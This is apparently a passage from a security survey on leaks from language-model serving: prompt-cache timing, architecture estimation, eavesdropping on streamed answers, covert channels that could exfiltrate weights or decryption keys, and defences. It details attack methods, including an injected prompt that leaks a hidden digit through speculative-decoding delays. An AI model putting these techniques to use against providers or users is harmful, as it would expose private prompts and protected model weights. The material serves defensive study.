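Many services keep a prompt's KV cache, the stored results of processing it, for a while and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. The first token of the answer then arrives sooner. If different customers share the cache, one customer can find out from this timing whether another has recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning.

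Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services for this leak in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measured the time to the first token. The researchers compared 250 of these times with 250 for completely new prompts. They attributed a difference to caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. On the chat services, a test cost at most $8.44.

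Tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared its cache only within a customer's organization, as its documentation stated. DeepSeek also cached prompts, but its response times showed no measurable difference between cached and uncached prompts.

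Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder than checking a guess. An attacker would have to find the prompt one token at a time, and Gu, Li and colleagues couldn't reliably detect a single extra matching token. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's guess in the cache, which makes the guess look correct on the next attempt.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists three attacks that reconstructed prompts with a 100% success rate. Such results may not carry over to a real service. Gu, Li and colleagues point out that one earlier simulated attack ran without network delays, needed a way to clear the cache, and took more than 200 measurements per token. A standard form with a few blanks for personal details would be a more realistic target.

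### From cache timing to architecture

The same test revealed information about the unpublished architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. Most embedding models are either encoders or decoder-only models. In an encoder, every token can draw on all the others, so changing the end of a prompt changes the stored results for its beginning. In a decoder-only model, each token draws only on earlier ones, so the results for the beginning stay valid.

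Gu, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's model responded faster when a new prompt shared only its beginning with an earlier one. The numbers it returned still changed with the ending, so OpenAI wasn't sending back a saved answer. Assuming the model is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, they concluded that it is decoder-only.

The reasoning is sound, but it answers only one yes-or-no question about the architecture. For a chat model, the answer would add almost nothing, because nearly all chat models are already known to be decoder-only.

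### Estimating the number of layers

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, used response times to estimate how many layers a model has. Their attack, NightVision, sends prompts of different lengths and asks for very short answers, so that most of the time goes into processing the prompt. For long prompts, they model the time as

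time ≈ β × layers × (prompt length)² × width + α

Here α and β depend mostly on the hardware and software. The prompt length is squared because each layer compares the tokens with one another. The attacker first measures open models of known size to find α and β, then times the secret model.

These measurements give only the product of the number of layers and the width. If the product is 131,072, the model could have 32 layers of width 4,096, 16 layers of width 8,192, or 64 layers of width 2,048.

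NightVision finds the width in a separate step, using log-probabilities, which some services return to show how probable the model rated each token it chose. This step doesn't use timing, and a provider can stop it by not returning log-probabilities. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens, while the timing part uses about 10 million. At 10,000 tokens per second, finding the width would take more than a year and the timing part about 17 minutes.

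Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by roughly 50%, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. The best estimates were closer, with the layer count for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct off by about 16%.

A customer who holds the encrypted model might not need the log-probabilities, because the file size gives a good estimate of the number of weights. In the standard design that Ellis and colleagues assume, each layer has about 13 × width² weights. The layers of the 32-layer model in the example would then have about 7 billion weights in total, compared with about 14 billion for the 16-layer model and about 3.5 billion for the 64-layer model. The file size could therefore show which of the three the customer has. The customer could also measure open models on the same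 hardware in confidential mode, so that α and β included the slowdown from that mode.

This shortcut would work poorly for a mixture-of-experts model, because the file contains every expert sub-network but each token uses only a few. Ellis and colleagues have not tested their timing estimates on services running such models.

Output speed also gives a clue to the model's size. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the minimum time per token is proportional to the number of layers and to the two-thirds power of the width. Doubling the layers would double that time, and doubling the width would raise it by about 59%. A busy server rarely reaches this minimum, so output speed is probably a rougher guide than the time to the first token.

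Fingerprinting a known model is much easier than measuring an unknown one. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only encrypted traffic to identify, with 97.7% accuracy, which of ten open models was answering. Their server had H100 GPUs, though they don't report using confidential mode.

### What an eavesdropper learns about conversations

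Many services use speculative decoding to produce text faster. A small draft model predicts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The service keeps the predictions up to the first wrong one. Predictable text therefore arrives faster, so the gaps between packets depend on what the model is writing.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found signs that OpenAI used methods that speed up responses to easy requests. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed, while the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy ones. This difference was evidence about OpenAI's serving software, but it did not identify which technique the software used.

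In tests, an eavesdropper could use the timing of GPT-3.5's answers to tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy. The same attack on Claude 3 Opus reached only 60%, because Anthropic sometimes sent several tokens in one packet. Using packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held raised accuracy to 100%. On the ChatGPT website, the eavesdropper could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time.

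These recordings can go out of date. After about a month, the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

An attacker who can also add text to the victim's prompt can learn more. Carlini and Nasr hid a number in a prompt on their own test system and added a question about its first digit. They worded the question so that the draft model always answered "no", while the large model usually answered correctly. A delay after the first token meant the draft model had been wrong. The best wording worked 97.2% of the time.

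Speculative decoding is now widely used. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google uses it in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that infers the number of correctly guessed tokens from packet sizes and identifies users' queries with over 90% accuracy.

McDonald and Bar Or showed that an eavesdropper can identify a sensitive topic without relying on speculative decoding. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed in thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations without false alarms, even if there was only one for every 10,000 others. That projection extrapolates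 well beyond the mix of questions they tested, and real traffic would be more varied.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model chooses different experts for different text, so it may leak more through timing. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from the complete list of experts that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had used. However, they already had the list and did not have to obtain it through a side channel.

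Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained such information through side channels in *MoEcho*, but their attacker runs code on the same machine or reads the GPU's performance counters. Pass-through and the counter lockout block those methods on a confidential GPU. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that identified the chosen expert with 100% accuracy, but the model had only two experts of very different depths and ran on an accelerator inside an Intel CPU. In most large models, the experts within a layer are the same size, so the choice of expert should affect the time much less.

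In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), the attacker is an outside user who gets their own text processed in the same batch as the victim's and fills up the space available to certain experts. The attacker learns about the victim's prompt from changes in the model's numerical output, not from timing.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that works out the choice of experts from response times alone. Such an attack would be difficult because a user can measure at most one delay per token, while Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the choices in all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b carry up to 206 bits per token.

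### Why the weights are safer

Like other timing signals, response times reveal very little about individual weights. Speculative decoding and expert selection are partial exceptions, since the weights influence both. But the user already receives the model's answers, which reveal far more about the weights than the delays do.

The closest anyone has come to stealing weights through a model's public interface was an attack that used the model's answers. Ellis and colleagues describe how other researchers recovered a production model's final layer in 2024, apart from an unknown rotation of its numbers. They used log-probabilities and a setting that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Providers have since restricted both. Confidential mode would not have stopped the attack, because the service itself was sending out the log-probabilities.

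### Providers' fixes

At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after Gu, Li and colleagues reported the caching leaks, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between customers. *Governing the KV Cache* traces the problem to services that look up cached results by the text alone. Including a secret value unique to each customer in the lookup prevents one customer's prompt from matching another's.

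Separate caches protect other people's prompts but not the architecture, because a user can run the embedding test with a single account. To hide the architecture, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay cached answers until they look uncached. If the service holds back only the first token while the GPU keeps working, the tokens that accumulate in the meantime could reveal the delay. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that delays every token by the same amount. Users then lose the faster response, but the provider still saves computing time.

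OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes for streamed answers in August 2025, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each message. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. McDonald and Bar Or tested three possible fixes on GPT-4o mini, with a score of 100% meaning perfect detection of the topic.

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
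|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They think the random text probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *NetEcho*. They found full defenses in only one of seven common ways of setting up a service, and recovered an average of about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. Their attacker could use the same application to collect similar conversations in advance, which is realistic for a colleague of the victim but less so for a stranger.

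Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a fixed rate, with empty messages when no token is ready. At one token every 80 milliseconds, the defense used less than 10% extra bandwidth and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. It would hide the pattern of fast and slow tokens, but it would hide the total length of an answer only if the service kept sending empty messages after the answer ended.

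None of these fixes hides how time to first token grows with prompt length, so NightVision's timing measurements would still work. A provider could make every prompt take as long as the longest one, but few users would accept that. It could more easily round response times up to a few fixed values, which would make estimates of the layers less precise. When the model runs on a customer's premises, the provider can build these delays into the approved image, and attestation would show if the operator had removed them.

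## How much could leak, and what reduces it

A program planted inside the confidential VM would need well over a year to send the weights of a 397-billion-parameter model through the NVLink timing channel that researchers measured on V100s, but only a few milliseconds to send the key that decrypts the weights. Many countermeasures slow a channel down, which protects hundreds of gigabytes of weights far better than a 32-byte key.

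### Sending the whole model

The 397 gigabytes of weights in NVIDIA's benchmark model, Qwen, come to about 3.18 trillion bits. The timing channel in *NVBleed* carried 70.59 kilobits per second between two V100s, so the transfer would take

3.176 trillion bits ÷ 70,590 bits per second ≈ 45 million seconds ≈ 521 days

This ignores errors. On average 4.78% of the bits arrived wrong, and the receiver can't tell which ones, so the sender has to add redundant bits. If each bit flips independently with probability p, information theory limits the useful share of the raw rate to

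1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.0478, H(p) is about 0.277, so the channel can carry at most 72.3% of its raw rate, or about 51 kilobits per second. The transfer then takes about 720 days. The loss is much larger than 4.78% because the receiver needs extra information to work out where the errors are.

On P100s the channel was slower, at 60.71 kilobits per second, but only 1.86% of the bits were wrong. After the same correction, the transfer would take about 699 days, three weeks less than on the V100s.

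A real attacker would probably need longer than either figure. The researchers measured errors by edit distance, which counts missing and extra bits as well as flipped ones. A missing bit shifts everything after it, which makes practical error correction harder. They sent only 10,000 random bits at a time, which took about a seventh of a second. Sending the model would take more than 300 million such messages, and nobody has tested whether the error rate would stay this low for two years.

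The channel through a remote GPU's cache is faster. At the 3.95 megabytes per second that Dutta and colleagues report, leaking the model would take about 28 hours. If the unit should be megabits, as their timings suggest, it would take a little over nine days, or about ten after correcting for errors.

Some covert channels don't need a second GPU. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the AI safety research institute MIRI, cites a 2020 experiment called BitJabber, in which a program made ordinary computer memory emit a radio signal. The signal carried 300 kilobits per second at close range and 100 through 15 centimetres of concrete.

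| Channel | Rate | 397 GB of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink timing, V100 | 70.59 kilobits per second | 521 days | 3.6 milliseconds |
| NVLink timing, V100, ideal correction | 51.0 kilobits per second | 720 days | 5.0 milliseconds |
| NVLink timing, P100, ideal correction | 52.6 kilobits per second | 699 days | 4.9 milliseconds |
| Memory radio signal, close range | 300 kilobits per second | 123 days | 0.9 milliseconds |
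| Remote GPU cache, if megabits | 3.95 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 65 microseconds |
| Remote GPU cache, if megabytes | 4 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 8 microseconds |

All of these times assume that a program with access to the secret is deliberately sending it, and that the channel works as well on a confidential GPU as it did on older hardware in quiet conditions.

The 70.59-kilobit NVLink channel had its sender and receiver in the same virtual machine. *NVBleed* states that isolation between virtual machines stops an attacker from directly causing contention with the victim. An accomplice outside a confidential VM might therefore get a much slower channel, or none.

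### Sending only the key

An operator who already has the encrypted model needs only the key to decrypt it. A single copy of a 256-bit key sent over the V100 channel would contain about 12 wrong bits, and would arrive intact about once in 280,000 attempts. If the sender sent nine copies and the receiver took a majority vote on each bit, the receiver would get the whole key right more than 99% of the time, after about 33 milliseconds. The receiver could check the result by decrypting a small piece of the model.

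If a defense made this channel a thousand times slower, sending the weights would take about 1,400 years, but sending nine copies of the key would take about half a minute.

### Why these rates don't apply to a side channel

An honest inference server doesn't deliberately encode secrets in its traffic, and the values of its weights hardly affect that traffic. If two sets of weights produce the same traffic, an observer can't tell them apart by recording more of it.

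In the *NVBleed* fingerprinting attack, recognising which of 18 applications is running reveals at most about 4.2 bits (log₂ 18), and recording the same application again adds no further information. By contrast, a covert sender on the same kind of link could transmit about 17,000 times that amount every second.

A measured covert rate isn't an upper limit on a side channel either, because a better receiver might get more from the same hardware. For a physical signal, MIRI uses a standard result called the Shannon–Hartley theorem to calculate a true limit:

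C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. C limits both planted and ordinary programs, but an ordinary one may leak far less, or nothing useful. A defender can reduce C by shielding, which lowers S, by jamming, which raises N, or by filtering, which narrows B.

### Countermeasures by channel

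| Countermeasure | Closes | Narrows | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server for one tenant | Contention that another tenant in the server could measure | Nothing further | The host, physical probes, response times |
| No NVLink switches shared between tenants | Congestion visible from another tenant's GPU | Nothing further | The same three |
| Equal-sized or constant-rate transfers | Lengths of individual transfers | Traffic volume on PCIe and NVLink | Power, emissions, CPU leaks |
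| Restricted telemetry | Readings from the blocked counters and sensors | Fingerprinting | Contention timing, outside meters |
| Refusing developer-tools mode | Profiling counters on the confidential GPU | Nothing further | Counters on a neighbour's GPU, all timing |
| Output limits | Nothing completely | Bulk theft of weights over the network | Keys, architecture details, physical signals |
| Short-lived keys | Later use of an expired delivery key | Time available to steal a key | An attacker who is ready when the model loads |
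| Guards, shielding and tamper detection | Probes and interposers, if the provider controls the site | Emissions outside the shield | Response times, software on the host |

Confidential mode already reduces throughput before a provider adds any of these measures. On a B300 server running the same Qwen model, NVIDIA measured a loss of 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. The loss comes from encryption and isolation, which don't hide timing or power use.

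One of NVIDIA's optimizations replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations with a single launch. This may incidentally reduce side-channel leakage, because the host probably has fewer separate events to time.

### Keeping other tenants off the machine

The Google Cloud test in *NVBleed* is the best evidence for giving a tenant the whole server. The test split four GPUs between two virtual machines, one for the victim and one for the spy. The spy could still use its own GPU to detect a pattern from traffic between the victim's two GPUs, even though neither machine was using the link between them. A spy with no GPU in the server couldn't have made this measurement.

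The cost of reserving a whole machine depends on how many of its eight GPUs the provider can use. The Qwen weights need at least three B200s, and the server also needs memory for users' conversations. If four GPUs were enough, reserving all eight would double the hardware bill, but a provider that can use all eight would pay nothing extra.

Keeping NVLink switches private is more expensive in a 72-GPU rack because it would mean reserving the whole rack. The alternative is to trust the rack's untested partitions.

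Both measures help mainly in a public cloud, since an operator on a customer's premises doesn't need to pose as a neighbour.

### Restricting counters, sensors and clocks

Limiting how often the performance counters can be read is a weak defense. In *NVBleed*, a spy that could read them only once per second still achieved an F1 score above 40% at identifying which of 50 Blender characters the victim was rendering, when guessing would be right 2% of the time. Without the counters, a spy in the same virtual machine as the victim, where it could cause contention, scored over 83% by estimating the traffic from its own transfer times.

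Blocking the counters should help more against attacks between virtual machines, because the researchers relied on the counters there. But the block has to cover the attacker's GPU too. A 2019 NVIDIA driver patch can restrict the counters, but the researchers point out that cloud customers can install an older driver in their own virtual machine. A firmware setting that customers can't change would be safer.

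Restricting clocks is also difficult. The spy timed its transfers with an instruction on the CPU. The researchers considered blocking that instruction, but legitimate programs use it to measure performance, and an attacker could build a substitute clock from timer interrupts.

By contrast, refusing developer-tools mode requires little more than a rule in the provider's key-release policy. But the rule works only if attestation is genuine, so the TEE.fail attack on the CPU could defeat it.

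### Hiding the pattern of transfers

A provider could hide the sizes of weight matrices during model loading with little overhead. The software would treat the weights as one continuous stream and cut it into 64-megabyte blocks, so only the last block would need padding. For 397 gigabytes of weights, the padding would add less than 0.02%. The software would also have to avoid pausing between layers.

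Hiding NVLink traffic during inference would be much harder. In the earlier example of a model with a width of 8,192, a 4,096-token prompt produced 4,096 times as much data per layer as a single output token. A constant rate fast enough for prompts would fill the links with dummy data while the model wrote its answer. A lower rate would make users wait longer for the first token. No published study appears to measure the cost of constant-rate NVLink traffic on a confidential GPU. The defenses that have been measured for chat traffic, such as sending tokens at fixed intervals, protect much less data.

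*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends adding noise and time delays to outside connections at SL5, the highest of its five security levels. Random delays make each measurement less accurate, but an observer who averages measurements from 100 repeats of the same prompt can reduce the effect of independent noise about tenfold. An operator with unlimited access to the model could do this easily.

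At that level, RAND also recommends constant inference time, which it defines as a running time that doesn't depend on the weights' values. This would remove timing differences caused by speculative decoding or the choice of experts. It would not hide the architecture, because a model with more layers could still take longer on every prompt. RAND reports no measured overhead for either recommendation.

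### Limiting how much data can leave

At SL4, RAND recommends that hardware limit the total output of the system that holds the weights. It gives 5% of the weights' size per year as an example and notes that the right threshold needs more research. For the Qwen model this would be about 20 gigabytes a year, or 5 kilobits per second. Copying all the weights through the permitted connections would then take 20 years, even if nobody noticed the theft.

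The limit would also restrict legitimate use. At four bytes per token, 5 kilobits per second allows about 160 tokens per second across all users, while MIRI describes services that produce thousands per second on each GPU. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its report were sharply divided. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and wouldn't interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The second group seems right about the harm for a model of this size and a busy public service. A small internal service could work within the limit more easily.

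*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea and suggests ways to use less of the allowance. The protected system could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. The draft, from a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

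At SL5, RAND has a separate limit for weights in a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month, and several people must approve every transfer. A 397-gigabyte model could still leave within that limit in eight months, so the reviewers would have to catch the theft.

A practical output limit can't protect a 256-bit key, which would pass through RAND's 5-kilobit-per-second connection in about a twentieth of a second. Output limits also don't apply to a signal that someone picks up with an antenna in the server room.

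### Keeping the sender out and protecting the key

The most effective countermeasure against a covert channel is to make sure there is no sender. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties involved audit the code that will handle the weights. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which different people compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs. This would catch a compromised build machine that inserted a sender after the audit.

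Auditing an inference server takes considerable work because the server depends on a large amount of third-party software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the server needs. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass the strict review it wants at SL4, and that securing or replacing them would take very significant effort. Even a perfect audit would leave ordinary side channels open, since they don't need malicious code.

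In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the confidential VM includes a temporary public key in its attestation report, and the key service encrypts the model key with it. If the VM then erases the matching private key, someone who breaks in later can't use it to decrypt a recorded delivery of the model key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights, and logging every request.

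Making the model key itself short-lived is harder. The provider can encrypt the weights again under a new key, but the old key will still decrypt any old copy the operator kept. The VM also needs the key while it decrypts the model, which takes about 40 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, or about 5 if eight GPUs each load their share in parallel at that speed. The fastest relevant CPU attack, TELESCOPE, needs about five seconds to read 256 bits once it has found them. Erasing the key after loading would stop an attacker who started after that, but perhaps not one who was ready during loading and already knew where to find the key.

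### Shielding and physical control

MIRI considers a situation much like a provider shipping its model to a customer. One party owns the data centre, and another installs monitors and sends inspectors because it doesn't trust the owner. MIRI proposes surrounding each group of eight racks with sheet metal, adding filters to the power cables, and transmitting radio noise inside the enclosure. Sensors would check for unexpected signals, and inspectors would open some of the machines to look for hidden hardware.

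Under the Shannon–Hartley formula, a signal using a band 1 gigahertz wide is limited to 1 kilobit per second when it is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. According to MIRI, tests indicate that some enclosures built to a US government specification weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion. An enclosure for AI racks would perform worse because it needs openings for air, power and cables.

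Power cables are harder to protect because a filter has to let the normal supply through, and commercial filters usually also pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. MIRI calculates that a 10-kilohertz band could carry between 10 and 67 kilobits per second on each cable, or up to 4.3 megabits per second over the 64 cables of an eight-rack group. At that rate, a planted sender could transmit the Qwen weights in under nine days. Adding noise could reduce the limit to tens of bits per second on each cable.

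Recovering weights from computation that isn't designed to leak them would be much harder. *BarraCUDA* needed at least 5 billion measurements per second, so a filter that passes only kilohertz signals should remove the detail that attack relied on. Slow changes in power draw would still get through and show when the GPUs were busy.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. This excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and the author recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the design. MIRI aims only to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second, which is slow enough to protect a large model's weights for years, but a key would still leak in a fraction of a second.

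Shielding does little against a customer who can open the enclosure. A provider would need its own locks, guards or tamper sensors, and the customer would have to accept them.

RAND asks for some of these measures at SL4, in addition to confidential-computing hardware that resists physical attack. It says the weights should not share a room with untrusted devices or be near a window or a thin wall. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the GPU's processors and memory wherever data is unencrypted, possibly with a mechanism that erases secrets when it detects an intrusion. They also require shielded racks, conditioned power and at least two authorized people in the room at all times.

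At SL5, RAND expects even models on a customer's premises to run inside a sealed, tamperproof device that can perform inference and limited fine-tuning but can't output the weights. (RAND specifies level 6 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.) In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models and considered SL5 impossible. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, and warn that chip makers need years to add the necessary hardware.

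These recommendations protect the weights better than the architecture. RAND says the architecture is harder to secure because it is much smaller and more employees need to know it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), RAND's Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended the security levels to techniques and design knowledge. They point out that someone can reveal some of these secrets in a short conversation, so a limit based on the size of the weights would do almost nothing to protect them.
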